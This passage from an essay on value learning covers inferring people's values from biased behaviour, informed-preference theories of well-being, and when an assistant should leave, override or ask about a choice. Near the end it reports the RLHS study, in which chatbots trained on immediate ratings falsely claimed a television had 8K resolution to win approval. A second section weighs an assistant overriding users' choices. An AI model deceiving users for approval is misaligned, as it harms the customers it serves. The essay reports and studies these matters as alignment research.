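The route nearly rules out the second explanation but does not help separate the first from the third. The first is still four and a half times as likely as the third only because it started that way. If all three had started equally likely, the first and third would each end up at about 48 per cent. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this problem, in which behaviour leaves open both what an agent believes about the world and what it wants.

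Evans and colleagues compared their learner with human observers. In one experiment, 120 people saw a walker who had gone to the café twice before and who knew where everything was. When she stopped for a doughnut, they rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. Other people saw a single walk with no such background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The learner ranked the same three explanations highest.

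In the last experiment, a walker ate doughnuts on two days out of three, and on the other day reached the café by a long detour around the doughnut shop. The learner put the probability that she preferred the café at 59 per cent. A learner whose model left out present bias would have concluded that she preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. The detour is like the commitments that some people pay for, because she gave up time to keep herself away from the shop.

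Of 50 human observers, 54 per cent also thought the walker preferred the café. With a margin of error of 7 points, that result is compatible with an even split. It is also a share of people, whereas the learner's 59 per cent is its confidence, so the two figures could be close even if the people and the learner reasoned differently. Nobody could check who was right, because the walker was fictional. Evans and colleagues acknowledged that the field needed a better standard than human opinion. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to human observers. They conclude that people who agree about each other's mistakes must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone.

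Even knowing the kind of bias may not be enough to infer a person's values. Present-biased people are often assumed to discount the future hyperbolically. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that the behaviour of people who discount this way generally reveals too little about their rewards to identify the best policy for them. For example, suppose an assistant could take the walker to the café by a quieter road, which lowers the trip's value by 3 units. If the café is worth 6 to her, the trip has a net value of 3 and is better than the doughnut, at −2. If the café is worth 0, the trip has a net value of −3 and the doughnut is better. Her route is consistent with both values, so the assistant cannot tell from it which option is better for her.

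### Can a learner discover the bias for itself?

Evans and colleagues had to tell their learner which biases to consider. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried instead to have a neural network learn from behaviour how people plan. They simulated people moving around 8,000 small grids, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, present-biased, overconfident or underconfident. Half of the simulated people also made random errors.

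Because of the impossibility theorem, the researchers had to add assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. This still allows the reversed pair, in which she seeks out what she dislikes, so they tried two further assumptions. In one version, the learner was given the true rewards on 7,000 of the grids, learned the planner from those and used it to infer the rewards on the rest. In the other, it was given no rewards, but the researchers assumed that people were close to optimal, so they started the network as a copy of a perfect planner and then adjusted it to fit the behaviour.

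The researchers scored each learner by how much of the available reward it could collect for the person using the values it had inferred:

| What the learner did | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that people were optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann noise | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
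| The same, without that starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one, but the last row shows that this depended heavily on the added assumption. Without it, the learner found out almost nothing about what people wanted. Yet when the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same, it correctly predicted 72 per cent of an unbiased person's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from a perfect planner. A developer who chose between the two by testing their predictions would therefore have picked the one that was worse at learning values.

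Neural networks were also inaccurate planners. For an unbiased person, an exact planning method collected 98.1 per cent of the reward, while the learned planners collected about 87 per cent. Shah and colleagues thought better networks might close this gap. But a better network would not remove the need for the assumption.

### A bias can reveal values, if the learner knows the bias

*Human irrationality* showed in simulations that a person with a bias can reveal more about her rewards than a perfectly rational person, as long as the learner has the right model of the bias. In one simulation, a driver merged into traffic. When she planned seven steps ahead, she drove much the same way however much she cared about speed, so the learner gained almost no information. When she planned only three steps ahead, she tried to overtake if speed mattered enough to her, and the learner gained about half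 the information it lacked.

The walker's bias is informative in the same way. A doughnut worth 10 now and −12 later has the same total value, −2, as one worth 1 now and −3 later, so an unbiased person who values the café at 6 passes the shop in both cases. With a β of 0.5, the walker stops in the first case but not in the second, where the doughnut is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 to her at the door. An observer who knows her β can therefore learn from her choice how much she enjoys the doughnut as she eats it.

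With the wrong model, the learner sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior beliefs. Shah and colleagues describe a student who underestimates how long a paper will take. She starts a month early, expects to need two weeks and misses the deadline. A learner that attributed this to present bias might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again. The error does not show up in the calculations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a wrong model of behaviour still yields a well-defined reward function, but it need not be the person's own.

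Several recent methods aim to measure the limits of people's thinking. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulated people who see an object in a maze, have to remember it, and then walk to the matching exit. From fewer than 100 steps, their method could estimate how quickly a person forgets. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) similarly estimates biases in attention, and *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) selects the tasks that will reveal most about how a person plans. Zhu and colleagues' method works because it is given the layout of the maze, the general form that forgetting takes and the goal of the task, and has to estimate only the strength of the forgetting. If the goal were also unknown, a person at the wrong exit might have forgotten the object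 or might have wanted that exit.

### Watching someone who is still learning

Some mistakes disappear with practice. A new user of a film service, for example, may try several genres before she discovers that she likes thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can infer from such a person's choices. They proved different results for two models of how people learn.

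In one model, an observer watches a person make choices and assumes only that her average shortfall from the best option shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do almost as well as she does by copying her latest choice, but cannot learn the rest of her values. Suppose she orders soup at the café every day. She may like all the dishes equally, or she may like soup and care nothing for the others. Soup is optimal in both cases, so the observer cannot tell them apart, however long it watches.

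In the other model, her choices contain Boltzmann noise, and her estimates of what each option is worth approach the truth. Her second and third preferences now show up in how often she picks them. With two options chosen in proportions p₁ and p₂, the observer estimates the difference in their rewards as

r₁ − r₂ = (1/β) × ln(p₁/p₂)

where β is the reliability parameter of the Boltzmann model. If she picks soup 73 per cent of the time and salad 27 per cent, the estimated difference is 1 unit when β is 1 and half a unit when β is 2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the average error of such estimates shrinks towards zero as choices accumulate, once she has tried every option. The observer has to know β, and whether similar guarantees hold for some other measures of error is still an open question.

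Both models assume that mistakes fade with experience. If the walker gave in at the shop door every day for a year, either method would infer that she prefers doughnuts. But some mistakes persist despite practice, as most of the errors over dominance did after training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their models omit the limits of human reasoning, which they leave to future work.

### Do the costs of thinking settle the matter?

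*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* offers a reply to the impossibility theorem. People have limited time and attention, and many of their biases may be sensible ways of using them. Someone who acts out of habit, for instance, saves the effort of planning. On this view, known as resource rationality, a learner should favour planners that would suit a person with these limits. The paper suggests that such a prior may succeed where a preference for simplicity fails, because it is based on the reasons behind behaviour instead of the length of the program that produces it.

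The prior makes some of the absurd pairs less plausible. Nobody with limited time would spend it searching for the worst option, so the anti-greedy planner and the reversed pair become very unlikely. A person who wants nothing has no reason to walk to a café, which counts against the empty reward function. But the greedy planner with a reward for everything she does remains quite plausible, because planning this way takes almost no thought and gets her everything she wants.

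To exclude that pair, the learner also needs limits on which reward functions are plausible. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* acknowledges a similar problem. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, a function that values exactly that sequence fits the purchases as well as one that ranks apples above oranges. The paper proposes treating functions that are hard to compute as less likely. But Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered measures of simplicity that include computing time, and argued that these don't rule out the absurd pairs either.

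Costs of thinking also bring in a new unknown quantity. Suppose the walker has no present bias, but resisting the smell of doughnuts takes an effort worth k units. She stops if

6 − k < −2

which is true whenever k is more than 8. She would also stop if resisting took no effort and the doughnut were worth 8 in total. The learner observes only that the café, minus the effort, is worth less to her than the doughnut. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) covers the related case of people for whom paying attention is costly. Its method produces a set of possible values and a set of possible costs, not a single answer for either. So resource rationality removes the most perverse explanations but turns part of the ambiguity about biases into ambiguity about costs.

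Armstrong and Mindermann add that a bias might be a good use of limited thought only in the environment where humans evolved. To explain the bias this way, a learner would have to assume that people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for, which they do not.

Researchers can measure the effort of thinking separately by varying it, for instance by doing the arithmetic for people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* similarly recommends giving more weight to choices that people make after longer thought. But the evidence that longer thought removes bias is mixed. In the disease problem, the framing effect was just as large among students who had to justify their answers.

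### What could informed choices add?

Every method above needs an assumption that behaviour cannot supply. An informed choice, made after a person has seen the bias or the argument about it, could supply some of them:

| Method | Assumption it needs | What informed choices could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | A full list of possible biases and how likely each one is | Evidence of which biases a person rejects, but no proof that the list is complete |
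| Shah and colleagues, with known rewards | True rewards on some tasks, and the same planner on the others | The rewards on those tasks |
| Shah and colleagues, without known rewards | People are close to optimal | A rough check, from how often people reverse their choices |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Mistakes fade with experience | A check on whether a long-standing habit is a mistake |
| Resource rationality | How costly thinking is, and which rewards are plausible | An estimate of the cost, from what changes when someone else does the work |

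People's informed judgments of their own choices fit most naturally into the method that starts from known rewards. Suppose an assistant shows the walker that she sets out for the café but ends up with a doughnut four days out of five, and she replies that she would rather have reached the café. The assistant could treat her reply as her true ranking of the two meals, infer that she has present bias, and allow for the same bias when it interprets her visits to the gym.

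That last step may fail because, as Shah and colleagues warn, people probably have different biases on different kinds of task. The basketball experts fit this pattern, since wording swayed them less only when the subject was basketball.

People can also describe how they reached a choice, which gives evidence about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who stays in a poker game against Bob with a strong hand. She may have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, and want his money. Or she may think Bob will win because he seems confident, and want to flatter him by losing. She makes the same move either way, but her reasoning shows whether she wants his money or to flatter him. But people's explanations are less reliable than this example suggests. Bernheim and colleagues found that people blamed their doubts on the riskiness of a sum that was guaranteed.

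Armstrong and Mindermann object to relying on people's judgments of their own rationality, because these depend on the person's history and on how the question is presented. They cite Slovic and Tversky's experiment. Humphrey and Kruse's results support this objection more strongly. If an assistant had shown people only Allais's argument, it would have recorded the original choices of those it persuaded as mistakes.

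An informed choice is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too. A log that included Savage's second look at Allais's problem would distinguish him from someone who kept the original answers, but two explanations would still fit every choice he made. Either he had preferred Gamble 3 all along and the percentages misled him, or he had preferred Gamble 4 and the ticket table misled him. To prefer the first explanation, the designers of a value learner have to assume that an informed choice is better evidence of what someone values than a first choice.

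## Is the informed choice the right standard for what someone values?

Many philosophers would trust a person's informed choice over her first one, and some go further and define her good as what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and thought clearly. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, lists Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi among the supporters of this view, called the full-information account of well-being. If it is correct, designers who trust informed choices have the right aim, although a few minutes with a table of lottery tickets gives a person far less than full information.

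### Lonnie's glass of milk

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about his body and circumstances and makes no errors in reasoning about how to get what he wants. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, even though Lonnie would find them distasteful. Railton concludes that clear liquids are what is good for Lonnie.

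Railton asks what the informed self would want for the actual person because becoming informed changes what someone needs. Lonnie-Plus already knows everything, so he has no wish to learn, but he may well want Lonnie to be curious. Railton also holds that the liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and tastes, not because Lonnie-Plus recommends them. Those same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend them.

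Richard Brandt had proposed a different test, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). A person repeatedly and vividly pictures the facts relevant to a desire, at times when they can affect it. Nobody tells her what she ought to want. The desire is rational for her if it survives this process, whatever it is a desire for, and irrational if it fades. Lonnie would have to picture repeatedly what milk does to a dehydrated traveller. If his craving survived, it would pass Brandt's test, even though Lonnie-Plus would still recommend clear liquids.

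Gilboa's test of rationality excludes new facts. In *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm* (2014), he calls behaviour irrational for a person if she feels uneasy or embarrassed when someone shows her an analysis of it. The analysis may use only what she could have worked out when she chose. A chess player need not be embarrassed to learn that a perfect strategy exists, because she could not have found it. Lonnie could not have known that he was dehydrated, so ordering milk was rational by this test, although it was bad for him.

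Gilboa wants to use the test to decide whether decision theorists should teach an axiom or change their theory. They should teach it if people regret breaking it once they understand it, and change the theory if people don't. In *Problems in Decision Theory*, Gilboa (2011) admits that the test can count people as rational because they don't understand an axiom. Suppose a theorist explains the independence axiom to two people who have made Allais's choices. One understands it and wants to change her answer, so by the test she was irrational, while the other doesn't understand it and keeps his answer, so he was rational. The test doesn't distinguish him from Allais, even though a person has to understand an axiom to violate it intentionally.

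Gilboa also distinguishes two kinds of rationality. A choice is objectively rational if one can convince any reasonable person that it is right, and subjectively rational if nobody can convince the person choosing that it is wrong. By these definitions, choosing Gambles 1 and 4 was subjectively rational for Allais, and choosing Gambles 1 and 3 was subjectively rational for Savage after he changed his mind. If both men count as reasonable, neither pair was objectively rational, because neither man convinced the other.

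Gilboa expected framing effects to be irrational for most people, because he had seen many students show them in class and none had tried to defend their choices. But many participants in the studies by Frisch and by McKenzie and colleagues did defend their choices. Students may also be reluctant to argue with their professor.

### What would Fred want?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea of informed wants to what a very powerful AI should aim for. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so an AI that handed him box A would not be helping him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

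Under the proposal, such an AI should act on the wishes that humanity as a whole would have if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It would act only where those wishes agree strongly enough. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent.

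The proposal goes well beyond supplying missing facts, because it also depends on what we would want if we were "more the people we wished we were." Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve must be stopped from hurting others. His real motive is hatred, although he believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it. Without the hatred, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Brandt's procedure could exclude it only if the hatred faded when Fred faced the facts.

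Yudkowsky described three ways in which such predictions become less trustworthy. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the actual person. Fred would agree about the diamond at once, but he might need years of education to understand other wishes, and might find some incomprehensible. "Spread" is uncertainty about which wish he would end up with. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't.

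Yudkowsky thinks friends should depart only a short distance from each other's stated wishes. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because humans predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering. He does not apply this rule to a genie, since he sees little moral difference between shooting Fred dead and granting a wish that will kill Fred after Fred has dismissed the warning. He would also give a person's distant future selves more power to veto an action than to order one.

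### Why correct a want at all?

If a person's wants determine what is good for her, it is unclear why anyone should correct them first. The philosopher David Enoch made this objection in 2005 by comparing wants to a watch. People keep a watch's battery charged because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If it did, the watch could never be wrong, and nobody would have a reason to improve it. Enoch argued that philosophers who correct people's wants before using them to define what is good must likewise assume that something other than those wants makes things good.

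Sobel replies that the correction concerns the options, whose nature doesn't depend on what anyone wants. A woman may want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she imagines, and the real one would be different. Sobel also describes a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester might vary the order of the flavours and have the taster cleanse her palate between them, so that she experiences each one accurately. The tester doesn't need an opinion about which flavour should win.

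Sobel's answer gives a good reason to trust Lonnie-Plus, but little reason to trust Savage's second answer. The tickets didn't give Savage a more accurate forecast of winning or losing than the percentages had, though a defender could say that they helped him grasp what he already knew.

### Can one adviser know every life?

Sobel himself raised a serious objection to the full-information account in 1994. An accurate forecast has to include what an experience would feel like, and some experiences make others impossible. For example, an adviser who has had many first kisses can no longer learn what a first kiss is like for someone who has never kissed anyone.

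*Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's argument by the blogger gwern, distinguishes two ways the adviser could learn about every possible life. It could live them one after another and remember them all, but the earlier lives would then affect how it saw the later ones. Or it could forget each life before starting the next. It would then judge each life without knowing the others, so its verdicts might contradict each other, and it would need another rule to combine them.

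Connie Rosati made a related objection in 1995, explained in a review by Norlin (1995). Suppose someone is choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. A normal person can fully appreciate either life only by being the right sort of person for it. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no character of their own on which to base a preference.

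Norlin answers that Rosati shows such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. Rosati's arguments also apply only to accounts that require the adviser to know everything about the options, not to accounts that require only what the person herself is capable of knowing. *Against utilitarianism* adds that Sobel's argument assumes the adviser must never err, a standard no moral theory could meet.

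These replies give up some precision, since an adviser with limited knowledge may recommend the wrong life. The objection is also much weaker for the choices in most of the experiments. An adviser can judge whether someone would rather have Gamble 3 or Gamble 4 without knowing what it is like to live a thousand different lives. In 2009, Sobel himself still considered informed desires the most plausible basis for well-being, though he accepted that his article did not answer every objection to them.

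### Does the adviser speak for the original person?

Learning so much might turn the adviser into someone with quite different tastes. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving theorems. The result depends on which question the informed self answers:

- Would the informed self want this?
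- Would the informed self, thinking about the labourer's situation, want the labourer to want this?

On Railton's account, what is good for a labourer is what his informed self would want for him, rather than what it would want for itself. The informed self might want to study difficult theorems, but they would not be good for a labourer who could not follow them, because his informed self would see that he would get nothing out of them.

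Rosati was not satisfied with this shift. Suppose a woman keeps pointing out her friends' faults. Her adviser has to feel their discomfort to understand it, and so wants her to stop. If she has no empathy, she may not care what such an adviser wants for her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who has no reason to order a chocolate pie even if an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want her to. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu responds by counting a person's ideals among her own motives. On that view, a woman who wishes she were kinder already has a reason to listen to an empathetic adviser, but a woman with no such wish does not.

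Shemmer's own objection is that Railton does not say how the adviser should decide what to recommend. An informed self who wanted leisure for himself and hard work for the labourer might merely be spiteful. Railton cannot require the adviser to be benevolent, because benevolence means promoting someone's well-being, and well-being is what Railton is trying to define. Shemmer also considers an informed self who has gone through a religious conversion that the facts allow but do not require. He might want the actual person to convert too, but it would be unreasonable for that person to convert merely because the informed self wants it.

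Shemmer therefore limits the adviser to advice that the person could in principle reasonably accept, for instance because someone she has reason to trust could see its justification. This limit excludes the convert's advice, but Shemmer argues that the resulting account no longer matches what people ordinarily mean by well-being. For a value learner, the difficulty grows as the informed self becomes less like the actual one. Savage could remember and compare both his answers, but the labourer has no way to check what a mathematician would want for him.

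### Is there a consistent person underneath?

The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) that full information might also leave someone with inconsistent wants. In their view, many behavioural economists picture a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that causes errors. These economists try to recover the inner agent's preferences by removing the shell's effects, which Infante and colleagues call preference purification.

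A man in a cafeteria picks cake when the cake is at the front of the display, and fruit when the fruit is at the front. An economist who wants to correct him has to assume that without limits on his attention, knowledge, reasoning or self-control, he would prefer the same food however the two were displayed. Infante and colleagues see no reason to assume this. The man could know everything about both foods, reason perfectly and still feel a stronger desire for whichever is at the front.

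This objection applies when observers assume consistency to identify the error, as Benjamin and colleagues did when they modelled their students' true preferences as obeying expected utility. It does not apply to Lonnie, who got a fact about milk wrong. An observer can avoid assuming consistency by asking the man in the cafeteria whether he minds being swayed by the display. If he does, the influence is bad by his own standard, but that still does not settle whether he should have cake or fruit.

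His answer might also depend on how he came to be informed. Railton suggests building a picture of the fully informed person from many limited changes in belief, but notes that this works only if their order does not matter in the end, "a big 'if'". In Humphrey and Kruse's experiment, opposite arguments persuaded people in opposite directions, which gives reason to doubt that the order is irrelevant. Someone who follows whichever argument she heard last would make a different informed choice if she heard the same arguments in the reverse order.

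One reply is to accept this result. Railton allows that an adviser may find several sets of wants equally good for a person. A reader's comment on *Against utilitarianism* goes further, suggesting that two lives are incomparable if some informed versions of a person recommend one and some recommend the other. That would be a case of incomplete preferences. Yudkowsky would call it spread, and would want an AI to leave the options open. But order can also matter because someone remembers the latest argument better. Her two answers then come from the limits of her memory, and an adviser who remembered both arguments equally well might give only one answer.

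### Can people trust their own reflection?

The philosopher Hilary Kornblith has raised a more general doubt about the value of reflection. In *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, Ambardekar (2024) divides Kornblith's case into two arguments, one about whether people know their own reasons and the other about whether reflection changes their minds for the better.

In a 1977 study by Nisbett and Wilson, shoppers chose the stockings at the right-hand end of a row four times as often as those at the left-hand end, but they attributed their choices to the knit, weave or workmanship. Kornblith infers that people who examine their reasons are often examining reasons they have made up.

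Ambardekar replies that a person can reconsider a question without knowing why she first answered as she did. He imagines a detective who suspects a butler, perhaps out of prejudice. The detective reviews all the evidence, sees that it points to a businessman, and changes his mind without learning what had misled him. Likewise, someone can choose afresh between two gambles without explaining her first choice, and her new choice may be sound even if she is wrong about the old one. Researchers should therefore be more cautious when people say they made a mistake, as many of Benjamin and colleagues' students did, than when people simply choose again.

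Kornblith's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that reflection may do little more than make people surer of themselves, because they accept evidence for what they already believe more easily than evidence against it. Ambardekar does not dispute this for people who reflect alone, but he argues that discussion can work better because people are good at finding faults in arguments they think are someone else's. In one experiment, researchers tricked people into thinking that their own arguments were another person's, and more than half of those who fell for it rejected the arguments.

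Ambardekar also cites a report on the cognitive reflection test. Of people who took it alone, 83 per cent got at least one of three questions wrong, but in groups of three or more, nobody got any wrong. These puzzles have answers that everyone can recognize as correct once somebody explains them. For moral and political questions, he relies on historical cases, such as the long public debate that turned many British people against slavery. He accepts that deep disagreement can harden people's views, and claims only that Kornblith has not shown social reflection to be unreliable.

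Discussion can help or hinder an attempt to find out what one person values. Her friends can show her that she has misread a probability, but they can also talk her out of a taste they do not share. MacCrimmon's executives may have come to accept the axioms because they reasoned better with a partner or because they deferred to an expert, and we cannot tell which from their choices alone.

### What it means to inform someone

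Whether an informed choice is the right standard for what someone values depends largely on what the person has learned. Experimenters have told people facts about the outcomes, shown them that their own answers conflict, and argued that they should follow a rule. People may revise their choices in each case, but for different reasons.

A revised choice has the clearest authority when the person revised it because of facts about the outcomes. For example, Bernheim and colleagues reminded people that a problem involved no risk. In Oprea's format, the reminder reduced people's bias towards the "safe" option in the riskless problems and hardly changed how often they played safe when the risk was real. It corrected a false picture of the options without suggesting that people should want something new, and Sobel's argument supports this kind of improvement. But facts can also mislead if someone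 presents them selectively, and Railton warns that a few salient features of an option may captivate a person.

Showing people an inconsistency leaves more for them to decide. Benjamin and colleagues' students clearly cared about conflicts between their answers, since they almost never revised answers that already agreed. But a conflict does not show which answer is wrong, or whether the rule connecting the two is worth following. Resolving the conflict may also create the preference it appears to uncover. Railton calls this a measurement problem, because merely reflecting on preferences tends to affect which ones people then express. Many of the students' revisions fit that description, by their own account. If a student resolves a conflict, that is good evidence that she does not want to hold both answers. Her choice of which one to keep would be better evidence of what she values if she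 made it again weeks later without seeing her earlier decision.

Arguments for a norm are the least secure basis for learning what a person values, because they can change her standards as well as her choices. The critical thinking course that Bishop and colleagues studied is a favourable case because the students had readily accepted the rule about money already spent in an easy example. When the teacher later showed them that they had broken it elsewhere, they were partly facing a conflict with their own judgement.

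Even so, the teacher chose the opening example. A teacher who began with Frisch's tennis club could have started from most students' view that the fee was a reason to keep playing, and argued for the opposite rule. To find out whether the students discovered their own standard or absorbed their teacher's, researchers would have to teach the opposite rule equally well to another class and see whether it lasted as long.

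## What should a value learner do with a choice that may be a mistake?

A value learner that books, buys or recommends things for someone has to act long before researchers could teach her opposite rules and see which one lasted. It can leave her choice as it is, override it or ask her about it. Which is best depends on how she would respond if she understood the choice. People in the experiments responded in four main ways:

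| Response | Example | What the learner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the choice when shown | Taking $15 over a lottery, then the same lottery over $15.50 | Point out the conflict and learn from the revised choice |
| Disowns the choice but repeats it | Buying cigarettes again after flushing the last packet away | Offer a commitment, and do not count each repeat as evidence of a value |
| Defends the choice | Keeping Allais's answers after reading Savage's argument | Keep the choice, and use a model that allows it to be a preference |
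| Has no settled view | Following the wording of the disease problem while torn between saving some people for certain and giving everyone a chance | Infer no ranking, and leave both options open |

If a person corrects her choice as soon as she sees the conflict, the learner may need to ask her only one question. A smoker who wants to quit may answer the same question honestly and still smoke an hour later, so she needs a different kind of help. If a person gets the arithmetic wrong, as with the gambles that list more large prizes, the learner can do the sums for her each time. When someone defends her choice, the learner needs to correct its model of her. A person with no settled view can still have firm opinions about some options. The woman choosing between flats did not know exactly how much quiet was worth to her, but she would have been wrong to take a flat that was worse than another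 at every weight she accepted for quiet.

The conflicts that Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects did not resolve are hard to place in any of these rows. A learner would have to ask such people again on another day.

### Why a fixed list of biases would not work

Designers cannot assign each known bias to one row of the table in advance, because people can respond differently to the same bias, as Savage and Allais did. One person may also correct one bias and defend another, which is partly why more than half of the people Herweg and colleagues tested fit no single category.

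Knowing which axiom a choice violates is not enough to predict whether the person will revise it. People corrected most of their violations of transitivity when the problem was a list of rising sums, but stood by most of their clear-cut violations when the lotteries gave them a reason to fear regret. Responses also change over time. Most of Frisch's students thought that money already spent should affect a decision, while students who took a critical thinking class still rejected that idea 16 months later.

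Figures for groups are still useful as a starting point. Suppose 30 per cent of violations of some rule are mistakes, and the learner gives this figure as much weight as ten observations of the person herself. If she then calls four of her own violations mistakes, the estimate for her rises to

(3 + 4) / (10 + 4) = 0.50

If she defends all four, it falls to 3/14, or 0.21. The learner would need a separate count for each bias, and perhaps for each kind of problem.

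### Leave, override or ask?

With an estimate of this kind, the learner can choose the action with the smallest expected loss. Suppose that leaving a mistake in place costs the person 10 units, and that overriding something she really values also costs her 10. Asking costs 0.5 for her time and trouble, and 15 per cent of the time it leads the learner to the wrong conclusion. If p is the chance that the choice is a mistake, the expected losses are:

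Leave: 10p

Override: 10(1 − p)

Ask: 0.5 + 0.15 × 10 = 2.0

| Chance of a mistake | Leave | Override | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.79 | 7.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The costs are invented, but the two probabilities resemble results from real experiments. Herweg and colleagues classified 30 per cent of clear-cut violations as mistakes. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people who resolved a conflict changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom 79 per cent of the time. The figures measure different things, because the 79 per cent covers only people who had endorsed the axiom beforehand and then resolved the conflict, while the 30 per cent also includes people who had rejected the axiom from the start.

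Asking has the smallest expected loss in both rows, but only by a small margin in the second. If the loss from asking were 0.7 instead of 0.5, overriding the choice without asking would be better at 0.79. A learner that cannot ask would leave the choice alone at 0.30 and override it at 0.79, so its decision would depend on which experiment its designers chose to rely on.

The two experiments disagree more sharply about branch independence, one of the rules that Allais's answers break. Herweg and colleagues counted 9 per cent of the clear-cut violations as mistakes, so the average loss would be 0.9 from leaving the choice alone and 9.1 from overriding it. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's data, all 12 people who resolved a conflict over this rule changed their lotteries to fit it, which would favour overriding, but 12 people are too few to settle the question. The experiments nearly agree on dominance,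 at 55 and 58 per cent, and asking is clearly best on either figure.

The result also depends on how reliable the answers are. At 0.30, asking is better than leaving the choice alone if fewer than 25 per cent of answers mislead. At 0.79, asking is better than overriding the choice only if fewer than 16 per cent do. The true rate could easily be higher than 16 per cent, since some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects changed their lotteries to fit even an absurd rule.

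The two errors can also cause different losses. If overriding a value causes a loss of 30 because the result is hard to undo, and the probability of a mistake is 0.79, the expected losses become 7.9 for leaving the choice alone, 6.3 for overriding it and 2.6 for asking. The case for asking is then strong, even though the choice is probably a mistake.

### Asking after the consequences are known

A value learner can get more reliable ratings by asking for them later. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people usually rate an answer as soon as they have read it. They have to guess its consequences, and the answer itself can influence their guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on sale has it. If the chatbot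 falsely says that one of them does, she will be pleased with the answer until the television arrives.

Their remedy is to simulate the consequences before asking for a rating. A language model predicts what the customer will do after the conversation, and then whether the product she bought meets her needs. The rater compares two conversations only after this simulation. The simulation may be wrong, but its errors do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so raising her hopes does not improve the chatbot's rating.

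Liang and colleagues trained small chatbots on either immediate ratings or ratings made with simulated hindsight, using about 10,000 comparisons for each type of advice. They scored a purchase at −1 if it failed the customer's requirement. If it met the requirement, its score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. Buying nothing scored 0. When a chatbot learned from immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training but the average score fell below zero, so customers would have done better on average to buy nothing. When it learned from ratings made with simulated hindsight, both satisfaction and the average score rose.

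They then had 200 people shop with the two kinds of chatbot. Each person rated the service before and after learning whether the product met the requirement, and buyers could return what they had bought.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
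| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots got nearly the same first ratings, although one had misled many of its customers. This is good evidence that immediate approval can be a poor guide to what people want. It is weaker evidence about human hindsight as a training signal, because the feedback used in training came from a language model instead of people. Liang and colleagues did compare the model's feedback with people's in a separate study.

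The experimenters also told each shopper what she needed, so hindsight only had to correct a false belief about the product. Hindsight would help less with Allais's problem, because Gamble 2 pays at least half a million dollars 99 times in 100, and a single simulated outcome would nearly always make it look safe. Someone who shares Allais's concern for security cares about the one time in 100 when it pays less. The learner could show her all hundred outcomes, but that would be much the same as showing her Savage's tickets, and people disagree about whether the tickets are the right way to see the problem.

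### Training people to answer as the learner expects

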